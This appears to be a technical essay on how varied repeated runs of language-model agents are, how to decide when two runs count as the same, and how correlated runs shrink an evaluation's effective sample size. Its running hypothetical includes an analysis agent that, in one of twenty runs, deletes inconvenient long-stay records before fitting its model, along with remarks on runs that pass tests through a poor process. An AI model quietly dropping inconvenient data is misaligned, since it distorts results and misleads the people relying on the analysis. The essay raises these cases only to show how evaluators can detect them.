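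One example is a very short story from Qwen3.5-35B that begins with "In". The most likely next token was "2045". "Obsidian", at rank 201, led to a good story about a place called Obsidian City, while a token seven ranks lower produced the misspelling "Ineeded". "Eco-Station", at rank 10,002, also led to a good story. No cutoff by rank could keep both good stories and exclude the misspelling. Larger models did slightly better, but the problem remained at every size.

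Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that base models become less certain about each next token as a text grows, whereas human writing does not become less predictable. They suggest that errors accumulate because a model occasionally picks a rare token, continues from this unfamiliar text, and drifts further from anything it has learned. Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduced the uncertainty but made the models worse at predicting human text, which means that the models covered less of what people write. Developers who use these methods therefore gain coherence but lose variety, and an evaluator who raises the temperature partly reverses this. The loss of coherence is likely to be serious for agents, because a tool call has a fixed format and one stray token can make it invalid.

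### Matching the amount of variety without matching its content

An evaluator could choose a temperature that makes the outputs as varied as a reference, such as human writing. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tried this with OLMo, an earlier model from the same family as Olmo 3. They took short openings from its training data and compared the model's continuations with the real ones. By their measure, the real continuations were as varied as a set of about 339 equally common, distinct outputs, while the model's continuations at ordinary settings were as varied as a set of about 297. Two other open models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, showed the same kind of gap. Both are base models, so post-training can't be the only source of missing variety.

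Raising OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 closed the entropy gap without restoring the missing continuations. About 7% of the output fell outside the region of text that the training data covered. The output was also less predictable than the real continuations when scored by a separate language model, averaging 4.94 against 4.68 (higher means less predictable).

Wu and Farnia compare this with their own method, which generates several continuations and gives more weight to the underrepresented ones. Only about 2% of its output fell outside the training data's region. The output's predictability score was 3.71, which they count as an improvement because they treat lower scores as better. But this score is further from the training data's score than the high-temperature score was, and it means the output is too predictable. The experiment therefore shows that a high temperature can produce the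 right amount of variety with some of the wrong content, but not that reweighting recovers the original distribution.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of finished answers to real users' questions. They selected 100 open-ended requests sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. At a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

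They repeated the test at a temperature of 2.0 with min-p truncation, a combination meant to increase variety. The share above 0.8 fell to 61%, and 81% remained above 0.7. This helped somewhat, but most answers to the same request were still close to each other.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between answers from two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Running several models is therefore a less reliable way to get variety than it seems. The similarity may arise because developers train on overlapping data or on the outputs of each other's models. Jiang and colleagues could not test these explanations because the companies don't publish their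 training details.

Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those answers were to different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues say the random pairs only illustrate the scale. A better baseline would be answers to the same requests from many different people.

### Asking for several answers at once

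Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which doesn't change the temperature. The user prompts the model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The user's software then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities.

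A model's tendency to give typical replies can produce variety when the prompt asks for several answers at once. If someone asks for one joke, the most typical reply is the most typical joke. If they ask for five, a typical reply is a list of different jokes, because repeating one joke five times would be strange. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reports that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. A plain request for a joke about cars always produced the same one, about a fork in the road, while the new prompt produced five different jokes.

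The probabilities may contribute little to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a prompt that just asks for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain prompt and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. These results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from putting several answers in the same reply, where the model can avoid repeating what it has already written.

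When a model lists several answers in one reply, the answers depend on each other, so five of them aren't five independent samples. Any probabilities the model states are also generated text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer when asked for only one. If the hospital agent is asked for five possible analyses and assigns a probability of 0.1 to deleting the longest stays, that number doesn't measure how often the agent deletes those records when it simply receives the task.

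### Is the variety lost or only hard to reach?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training determines the collapse in variety and that changes to sampling alone cannot repair it. Zhang and colleagues present their prompt as a way around the collapse that needs no further training. These conclusions seem to conflict, but variety can be "lost" in different senses.

A useful definition of a lost approach has to depend on whether the model can still carry out the approach once it starts, and whether any practical way of sampling makes it start. Zero probability can't be the test, since every text remains possible in principle without truncation.

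In one experiment that kept the model's weights fixed, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two tokens of a text to openings they had found to lead to valid completions, then let the model continue as usual. The average distance in meaning between outputs was 0.40. Among ordinary sampling settings that kept at least 80% of outputs valid, the best reached 0.33 with top-k truncation and 0.25 without truncation. The scores varied a lot between tasks, and the labels came from a language model that agreed with people about 81% of the time. Still, the extra variety came from the same weights, so the model could continue well from openings it would rarely choose.

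List prompts provide similar evidence, because the jokes in a list also come from unchanged weights. A prompt can also reduce variety. Sha and colleagues used an automatic method to find a prompt that made the released Qwen3-8B play better. Against one simple opponent, that prompt reduced the number of different games in 200 from 96 to 6. An evaluator who saw only those six games would be wrong to conclude that the model can't play others.

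The opposing evidence mostly shows that particular remedies fail. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their written reasoning, to test whether it was steering every output to the same answer. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, and variety hardly changed. This rules out one remedy for these models, but the experiment didn't test others, such as asking for a list or forcing an unusual opening. The result also doesn't hold for all models. In the games, Sha and colleagues found less variety with reasoning than without it in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already almost deterministic.

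The failure of higher temperatures fits both views equally well. A model that has lost an approach will look the same at a temperature of 1.3 as one that gives the approach's first token a probability of one in 10,000.

Someone with access to a model's weights could distinguish the two cases directly. For the hospital agent, they would take a survival analysis written by a person or another model and compute its probability under the agent's model before and after post-training. They would then write the first step of the analysis into the trajectory and let the agent continue. If the probability has fallen but the agent finishes the analysis competently, post-training has suppressed the approach but left the ability intact. If the agent makes mistakes or returns to its usual regression, more than the first choice has changed. An outside evaluator without the weights or token probabilities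 can only approximate the second step, by instructing the agent to begin with a survival analysis.

The experiments closest to this test used short texts and small games. They suggest that at least part of the missing variety is suppressed rather than lost. But an agent makes many decisions in a run, so the effect of forcing its first step may not last. For example, an agent that starts with a survival analysis can still switch, ten tool calls later, to the regression it usually runs.

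## When two runs count as the same

An agent can fit the same regression in nearly every run and still word each run differently from the first sentence. The finding that post-trained models repeat themselves is mostly about methods and answers, so it is compatible with the finding that the text of repeated runs of real agents diverges within a few tokens. Anyone counting the different runs in a set therefore has to decide which differences matter.

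### Four levels of comparison

Two runs can match in their exact text, their sequence of tool calls, their approach to the task, or their outcome. The table applies these four levels to the hospital agent's twenty runs. The count of five approaches comes from the earlier tally, and the other counts are made up for illustration.

| Level | Two runs match if they | Kinds among the 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
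| Exact text | contain the same tokens throughout | 20 |
| Tool calls | make the same calls in the same order | 12 |
| Approach | use the same statistical method | 5 |
| Outcome | reach the same conclusion about the drug | 2 |

Runs that differ at one level often match at the next. One run may begin with "I'll load the table" and another with "First, let me load the table", but both then make the same tool calls. Two runs may take the same approach through different sequences of calls, for example if both fit the adjusted regression but only one lists the column names first. Runs with different approaches, such as a regression and a comparison of similar patients, may both reach the conclusion that the drug shortened stays.

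Two runs can also match at one level and differ at the next. They can make identical calls but get different results if someone updates the hospital's table between them. Many agents do all their work through one tool that runs code, so if an evaluator compares only tool names, a regression and a survival analysis may both appear as three calls to that tool. Two runs can also share an approach but reach opposite conclusions, for instance if one regression includes age in years and the other uses broad age bands.

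### What the first different token measures

Bjarnason and colleagues measured both ends of this scale, text and outcome. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified from three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran with two scaffolds, at its usual temperature and at 0. For pairs of runs on the same bug, the researchers recorded the position of the first token that differed.

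With the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview's runs split at a median of token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at 0. Qwen3-32B's runs split at a median of token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it, because the rounding effects described earlier still made the runs differ. Even these later splits came within about the first 1% of the run.

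Early splits are expected in long texts. If the chance of a mismatch were the same at every token, medians of 5 and 56 would correspond to chances of about 13% and 1.2% per token. Chances this large compound quickly over a run, whether or not the agent has made any real decision.

Temperature 0 didn't make the benchmark scores steadier either. Over ten passes, the standard deviation of the score was higher at temperature 0 for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and the same for the other two. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. One model's average score fell. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%.

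Runs that split almost immediately still tended to end the same way. For DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, the pass@5 and pass^5 figures imply that all five runs on a bug failed 47% of the time and all five succeeded 16% of the time, so all five had the same outcome about 63% of the time. For Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold, all five had the same outcome 73% of the time.

The position of the first different token shows where two texts diverge, but not how much they differ. A synonym at token 5 counts the same as a change of method there. The measure also ignores everything after that token, so it can't show whether the runs later return to the same steps or whether the difference affected the result.

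The two Django runs with 93 identical tokens and opposite outcomes illustrate the last problem. The task was to add a method to Paginator, a class that divides results into pages. The runs' first searches differed only in location, and the run with the narrower search still found the right file. It failed later, when the agent inserted the new method where it broke the file's syntax.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94. A single pair of runs can't establish this, because the agent might have inserted the method correctly on another attempt after the same narrow search. Someone could test this by generating many continuations from each version of token 94 and comparing their success rates.

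### Tool calls and their arguments

A tool call has a name and arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much each varies. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each at temperature 1. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

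Pairs of runs had an average similarity of 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, on scales where 1 means identical. Final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were identical. An evaluator would therefore find much more repetition in these runs by comparing tool names than by comparing final messages.

Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how Yagubyan calculated the two numbers. The comparison of tool names allows for an extra step in one run, but the comparison of arguments matches calls strictly by position, so an extra call at the start shifts all the later ones. An email with the same recipient and text in both runs counts as a mismatch if it was the second call in one run and the third in the other. Yagubyan lists this among the study's limitations.

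Agents failed more often on tasks where their tool sequences varied more between runs. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time for combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Difficult tasks may explain some of this, since they can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. Similarity of arguments had no detectable relationship with correctness. Many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignored capital letters, and the grading checked only the arguments that mattered most for each task. Arguments still matter, because an agent that calls the right tools in the right order fails if it sends the email to the wrong person.

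Temperature also affected actions differently from text. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested an agent that answered questions by searching for documents, opening them and submitting an answer. Across 200 questions at a temperature of 0.7, four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of a question. A smaller test varied the temperature, using 20 questions and running each one five times at each setting.

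| Model | Different sequences in five runs at T = 0 | At T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

At temperature 0, two of the models took the same actions every time. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, coding agents still produced different text at that setting, and their scores varied as much as before. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they aren't directly comparable. But a claim about whether temperature 0 makes an agent repeatable is incomplete unless it specifies whether it is about the agent's text, actions or scores.

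### From the search to the answer

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, compared runs at several levels. They studied a deployed assistant that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. They ran it ten times on each of 739 questions, which gives 45 pairs of answers per question and 33,255 in total. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair conveyed the same thing and found a difference in 8,092 pairs, so about 76% matched. The wording varied much more than the meaning. A score based on shared words and phrases averaged 0.49, while a score for similarity of meaning averaged 0.90.

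For each pair with different answers, the researchers looked for the first step at which the runs differed.

| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collection | 5.9% |
| Nothing before the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

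The most common difference was how many searches the agent sent out together in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that how the agent plans its searches is the main cause of inconsistency. Their comparison can't establish this because they left out the pairs with matching answers. If those pairs also began with different numbers of searches about 20% of the time, the number of searches would have no bearing on whether the answers agreed.

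In 1,454 pairs, the runs differed only in the final answer. Most of these answers differed in completeness or in ways that were hard to classify, but in 185 pairs the answers contradicted each other on facts. In one pair, a production sandbox (a separate working copy of the system) cannot be reset according to the first answer, but can be reset with caution according to the second. A count of search strategies would miss this contradiction, which matters to the user, because both runs used the same approach.

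The claim that such runs followed the same steps depends on a cutoff that Gupta and colleagues chose. They compared the words in the two runs' searches, ignoring small differences, and put a pair in the "nothing before the final answer" group if the searches had a similarity of at least 0.85 or if neither run searched. A stricter rule would move some pairs to another row of the table. The researchers didn't try other cutoffs and warn that the percentages may depend on the ones they chose.

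### The same decision, sampled many times

Whole runs are hard to compare because a difference in one step changes the situation in all later steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is mainly about a training method, avoids this problem by sampling one decision repeatedly from the same starting point. For this test, the researchers used a small model they had trained to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. They took two random decision points from one run of each of 32 tasks and generated 32 new responses at each of the 64 points, at a temperature of 1.

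Each response contained written reasoning and a command. The researchers compared only the actions that the simulator carried out, so differences in reasoning didn't count. At 41 of the 64 points, all 32 responses led to the same action. At the other 23, two responses led to different actions about 39% of the time on average.

Even when all 32 samples agree, other actions could still have a combined probability of up to 9%, at the 95% confidence level. But the pattern fits the earlier description of a run as a few real choices among many steps that follow from them. Averaged over all 64 points, two responses disagreed 14% of the time. Runs in this experiment averaged eight or nine decisions. If the decisions were independent, two runs of that length would take the same actions throughout only about a quarter of the time. Most pairs of runs can therefore differ somewhere even when most individual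 decisions are nearly settled.

The figure of 41 out of 64 may not hold for other agents. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had already brought its success rate to about 96%. The simulator also makes it easy to tell whether two actions are the same, because it accepts a limited set of commands. An agent that writes its own code can express the same action in many ways.

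### Order, parameters and method

Some pairs of runs are hard to classify even after an evaluator has chosen a level.

One such case is a pair of runs with the same steps in a different order. In one of Yagubyan's tasks, the agent has to check the weather in San Francisco and New York and send an email if it is cold. It doesn't matter which city the agent checks first. The tool names are the same either way, but comparing the arguments by position gives two mismatches. Order does matter when one step affects the information that another step uses. Sending the email before checking the weather would be a real difference, because the email depends on the result. Likewise, deleting the longest stays changes the hospital agent's estimate only if the agent does it before fitting the regression.

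*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares a coding agent's run with several successful runs on the same bug. One score depends on whether the agent took the same steps in roughly the same order, and another counts matching steps in any order.

Another difficult case is the same plan with a different parameter. Suppose one run of the hospital agent deletes stays longer than 60 days and another deletes stays longer than 90. Someone who wants to know whether the agent removes inconvenient data should count these runs as the same. Someone studying how much the estimated effect depends on the analyst's choices should count them as different, because the cutoff is one of those choices.

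A rule that ignores small differences between runs can also fail to produce clear groups. AgentLens can treat two readings of a file as the same step if the line ranges overlap by at least 30%. Suppose three runs read lines 1 to 100, 51 to 150 and 101 to 200. The second run matches the other two, but those share no lines. An evaluator could therefore count one kind of run or two, depending on which runs they group first. When Sahoo and colleagues merged the same successful runs in different orders, the accuracy of the resulting scores changed for three of the ten sets they tried.

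Runs can also reach the same result by different methods. Sahoo and colleagues describe five successful runs, each from a different model, on one bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests. The runs took between 4 and 34 steps. In one, the agent corrected the relevant line, added a test, ran the tests and reviewed the change. In another, it made an edit and stopped without checking it. These runs count equally toward a pass rate, but a company deciding how closely to supervise an agent would want to tell them apart.

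The same example also shows that it can be unclear whether runs had the same outcome. According to the descriptions in *AgentLens*, two of the five runs passed the tests without ever editing the library's source code. Either the tests could pass without a fix, or the analysis missed an edit.

Comparing runs with known solutions can create the opposite problem, because a low similarity score could lead someone to discard a valid but unusual run as an error. AgentLens classified 122 of 1,136 successful runs as lucky, meaning that the agent had passed the tests through a poor process. Sahoo and colleagues found that 15 of the 122 were valid solutions that differed from the reference runs. In one, the agent fixed a bug in the code checker pylint by making two functions return early, whereas the reference runs had changed other parts of the code. An evaluator looking for unusual approaches would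 want to keep such runs.

Even short answers need a matching rule. In Mehta's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct 43.6% of the time when its answer had to match the reference exactly, and 81.5% when either the answer or the reference only had to contain the other. The looser rule still rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

### Choosing the level before counting

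Computer scientists have had a similar argument about when two programs use the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, every program counts as its own algorithm, even if it differs only trivially from another. At the other, all programs that do the same thing count as one algorithm, so quicksort and mergesort would be the same even though they sort a list in very different ways. The paper calls the choice between such definitions "a subjective decision".

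*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no single definition of sameness can capture the ordinary idea of an algorithm, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) settles for a family of definitions, each of which captures the idea to some degree.

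Whether two runs count as the same depends on why an evaluator is comparing them. To find out whether a provider's software reproduces its output exactly, the evaluator needs to compare text. To search for dangerous commands, they need to compare tool calls and their arguments, and to estimate the success rate, they need only outcomes. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents that answer business questions from company data. The tests check whether an agent interprets a question the same way each time, so two runs with different database queries can still count as the same.

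The best grouping may not match any of the four levels. If we want to know whether the hospital agent deletes inconvenient records, the twenty runs fall into two groups, with one run that deletes them and nineteen that don't. Whether a run used a regression or a survival model doesn't matter for this question. If one of the fourteen ordinary regressions had also left out a few long stays, it would belong with the run that deletes records, even though a tally by approach would count it with the other thirteen.

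The evaluator should choose the rule before counting. In the hospital example, the same twenty runs contain anywhere from two to twenty kinds, so someone who chose the level afterwards could describe the agent as almost uniform or as completely different every time. The evaluator may need to read a first batch of runs to write a sensible rule, but can then apply it to a new batch. If a later run exposes a gap in the rule, they should revise it and sort all the runs again.

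It also helps to have several people apply the rule independently. Sahoo and colleagues asked five software engineers and two language models to sort 200 actions into exploring, editing, checking and organising, and measured 96% agreement. Judging whether two complete runs take the same approach is probably harder, and low agreement would mean that the count of distinct runs depends on who did the sorting.

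## How repeated runs can be independent and still add little information

Evaluators who find many near-copies among their runs may be tempted to discount them. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The runs look alike.
2. Runs that look alike are correlated.
3. A hundred perfectly correlated observations carry no more information than one.

If all three hold, a hundred near-identical runs count as one, and the fourteen regressions in the hospital example are a single observation.

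Runs of one task can be nearly identical and still independent, so it is a mistake to infer that they are correlated because they look alike. If they are independent, every run counts towards the estimate of the agent's success rate on that task. When an evaluator uses the runs to draw conclusions about other tasks, they are correlated because they share a task, not because they look alike.

### Alike but independent

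Two runs are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. If a coin lands heads 95% of the time, about 95 of every hundred tosses will be heads, even though no toss affects any other. An agent that chooses the adjusted regression 95% of the time is like this coin, provided each run starts afresh with its own random numbers and no access to the other runs. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (2026) describes repeated runs of its agent as independent random executions, many of which are near-identical at a low temperature. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people can't be tested with independent repeated runs, because they can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

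If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the share of successes in n independent runs has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/n). The formula doesn't depend on how similar the trajectories are. A very repetitive agent is even easier to measure. With 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs half the time and 2.2 points for one that occurs 95% of the time.

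In the hospital example, the agent used the adjusted regression in 14 of 20 runs, an estimated rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. An evaluator who merged all runs that used the same approach would have only five observations, one for each approach, and would estimate the rate at 20%.

If an agent always does the same thing, its runs are independent. It chooses the regression with probability 1, and that probability is still 1 after an evaluator has seen another run. The correlation between runs is undefined rather than 1, because calculating it means dividing by the variance, which is zero.

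One run of this agent already gives the right estimate, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance that the agent never varies. After one run, the agent might still be one that chooses the regression only half the time. The other 99 runs add evidence that it is consistent, because an agent that did something else in just 5% of runs would have less than a 1% chance of choosing the regression 100 times in a row. Real agents only approach this extreme. Bjarnason and colleagues found that benchmark scores varied even at temperature 0.

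Nearly identical runs add little to a search for other approaches, even when they are independent. Fresh random seeds and clean environments won't help, because they remove dependence between runs without changing which approaches the agent tends to choose.

### Runs of one task share its difficulty

Suppose an agent succeeds 92% of the time on half of the tasks in some category and 8% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. An evaluator who picks one task at random and runs it a hundred times will see about 92 successes or about 8. Either result is a good measure of the agent's success rate on that task but a poor estimate of its average across the category.

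The result of one run now changes what the evaluator should expect from the next. Before any runs, the chance of success is 50%. After one success, the task is probably easy, and the chance of a second success is 85%. So runs that are independent on any given task are correlated when the task is chosen at random.

The cost of this correlation follows from the variance of a sum. Let Yⱼ be 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails, let μ be the average success rate over all tasks, and let v = μ(1 − μ) be the variance of a single result. Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task, so that their covariance is rv. The variance of the sum of n runs is the n separate variances plus the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

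Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv[1 + (n − 1)r]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. If every run were on a different, randomly chosen task, the average of m runs would have variance v/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective sample size: the number of independent observations that would estimate the average success rate as precisely as the n runs. The factor 1 + (n − 1)r is the design effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, trace it to survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. With r = 0.1, unlimited runs of one task are equivalent to ten independent observations, and with r = 0.7, to 1.43.

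The number r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If a task has success rate p, two runs of it both succeed with probability p². Their covariance is the average of p² over all tasks minus μ², which is the variance of p. Therefore

r = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

In the example, each task's success rate is 0.42 away from the average of 0.5. The variance of p is 0.42², or about 0.176, and μ(1 − μ) is 0.25, so r is about 0.71. It would be 0 if all tasks were equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

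An agent that always gets the same result on a given task therefore has r = 1 if it solves some tasks and not others, and repeating a task adds nothing to an estimate of its performance on tasks in general. In Wang's example, one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. Repeating the test would reproduce these scores exactly, but a new set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five points, so the second model isn't reliably better.

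The same reasoning applies to conclusions about language models in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, accepts that repeated answers from a model may be independent draws. Treating them as answers from separate participants still overstates the effective sample size, because they come from the same network with the same training. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. If a study averages 20 runs from each of three models, its sample size for conclusions about models in general is three.

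### Fifty tasks with ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator picks 50 tasks at random, runs each ten times, and finds a correlation of r = 0.7 between runs of the same task. The ten runs of one task then count as 10/7.3, or 1.37, independent observations. All 500 runs count as about 68, and running each task more times would add little.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
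| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 59 |
| 5 | 250 | 66 |
| 10 | 500 | 68 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 71 |

With one run on each of 500 different tasks, the effective sample size would be 500.

If the agent succeeded about half the time, a formula that treated the 500 runs as independent would give a 95% margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points. The correct margin is wider for tasks in general, about ±12 points, and narrower for these 50 tasks alone, about ±2.4 points. For the 50 tasks, only variation between runs of the same task can cause an error, and that is 30% of the total variance.

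*New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls the success rate on the tasks in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on similar tasks "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most evaluators want the generalized figure, since they use a benchmark to learn about an ability. Wang mentions exceptions, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a set of important open problems.

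Replacing 500 with 68 in a standard formula doesn't always give an accurate interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated data in which each person had written several texts. Intervals were accurate only when they used both an effective sample size and the appropriate degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the number of people. For an agent, the number of tasks takes the place of the number of people. With 50 tasks the adjustment is tiny, but with five tasks a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, however many runs there are.

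An evaluator with a limited budget should usually add new tasks before repeating existing ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four runs each than with ten tasks and 40 runs each. Once the evaluator has used every available task, only more runs per task can reduce the error further.

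### Measured correlations

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. On a set of 150 items, the correlation r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to a model's size. With one of the prompts, r was 0.89 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 26 billion.

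Zhang and Martinez estimated how often each model accepted a wrong answer, using a standard statistical method that assumes repeated judgments are independent once the correct label is known. Because the method ignores the correlation between judgments of the same item, its 95% interval missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. Their own method gives each item its own acceptance rate and treats the judgments as independent given that rate. Ten judgments of one item are therefore ten observations of how the model judges that item, even if they are worth fewer than two for estimating the model's error rate over all items.

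Mustahsan and colleagues measured r for models on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, and on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. They usually ran each question 64 times. Bay and Yearick calculated r from another team's records of two Llama 3 models answering each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times.

| Study | Repeats per item | r | What the repeats of one item are worth |
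|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez, judging answers | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.07–1.81 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.2 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | 64 | 0.50–0.74 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Bay and Yearick, mathematics | 10,000 | 0.41–0.61 | 1.6–2.5 |

Ten thousand answers to one problem thus give about as much information about a model's average score across problems as two independent observations. Bay and Yearick rightly limit this result to estimating that average. All 10,000 answers count when estimating the success rate on that one problem.

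GPT-4o attempted 53 of the easiest GAIA questions 64 times each and succeeded in 22.7% of the 3,392 runs. One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues give treats all the runs as independent, which would put the margin of error at ±1.4 percentage points. Their published interval, from 14.0% to 31.4%, is about six times as wide because it accounts for variation between questions. With their measured r of 0.56, the 3,392 runs provide about as much information as single runs on 93 different questions.

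Estimates of r can be too high when there are only a few runs per task. For the same model and questions, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.65 from two runs per question and 0.56 from 64. They measured the variation between questions by comparing each question's average score. With two runs, those averages also vary by chance, and this alone would raise the estimate to about 0.64. Bay and Yearick recommend a standard formula that subtracts the chance variation:

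r = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

Here W is the average variance among runs of the same task, and B is n times the variance of the task averages.

### A high correlation doesn't mean a consistent agent

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend r as a measure of an agent's consistency, but r also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. On the hardest GAIA questions, r was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, and they concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent. Yet their figures imply that two runs on the same question had different outcomes about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5, so GPT-4o was more consistent in that sense.

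GPT-4o had a success rate of only 6.6%, so its runs mostly agreed. But its results also varied little from question to question, because nearly all the questions were too hard for it, so even a small amount of variation between runs makes up most of the total. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will repeat its result should report how often two runs of a task disagree, and use r to decide how many runs and tasks to use.

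NIST gives another example of this difference between tests with similar average scores. A set of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question than results on the logic questions, but less between attempts at the same question. Repeating a question would therefore add less to an estimate of the average score for tables than for logic.

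### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Extra runs can add much more information when the goal is to compare two agents. A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. The relevant r is then the correlation between repeated measurements of that difference, which can be much smaller than the r for either agent's score.

Wang measured this for many pairs of models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, variation between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a comparison as variation between runs. For two versions of a model that came from the same starting point, variation between the bugs in SWE-Bench-Verified contributed about a sixth as much as variation between runs.

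Variances are the squares of standard errors, so a ratio of one to six means that the bugs account for only 1/37 of the variance of the difference. The ceiling is therefore 37 independent observations per bug, compared with about two for the single scores in the table above. By Wang's calculation, averaging 36 runs per bug would reduce the standard error of the comparison to about a quarter of what it is with one run. An evaluator who calculated r from one agent's scores would wrongly conclude that the extra runs weren't worth making.

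### Why majority voting stops improving

Developers also use repeated runs to choose an answer by keeping the most common one. More runs make them more certain which answer the agent gives most often, but don't make that answer more likely to be right.

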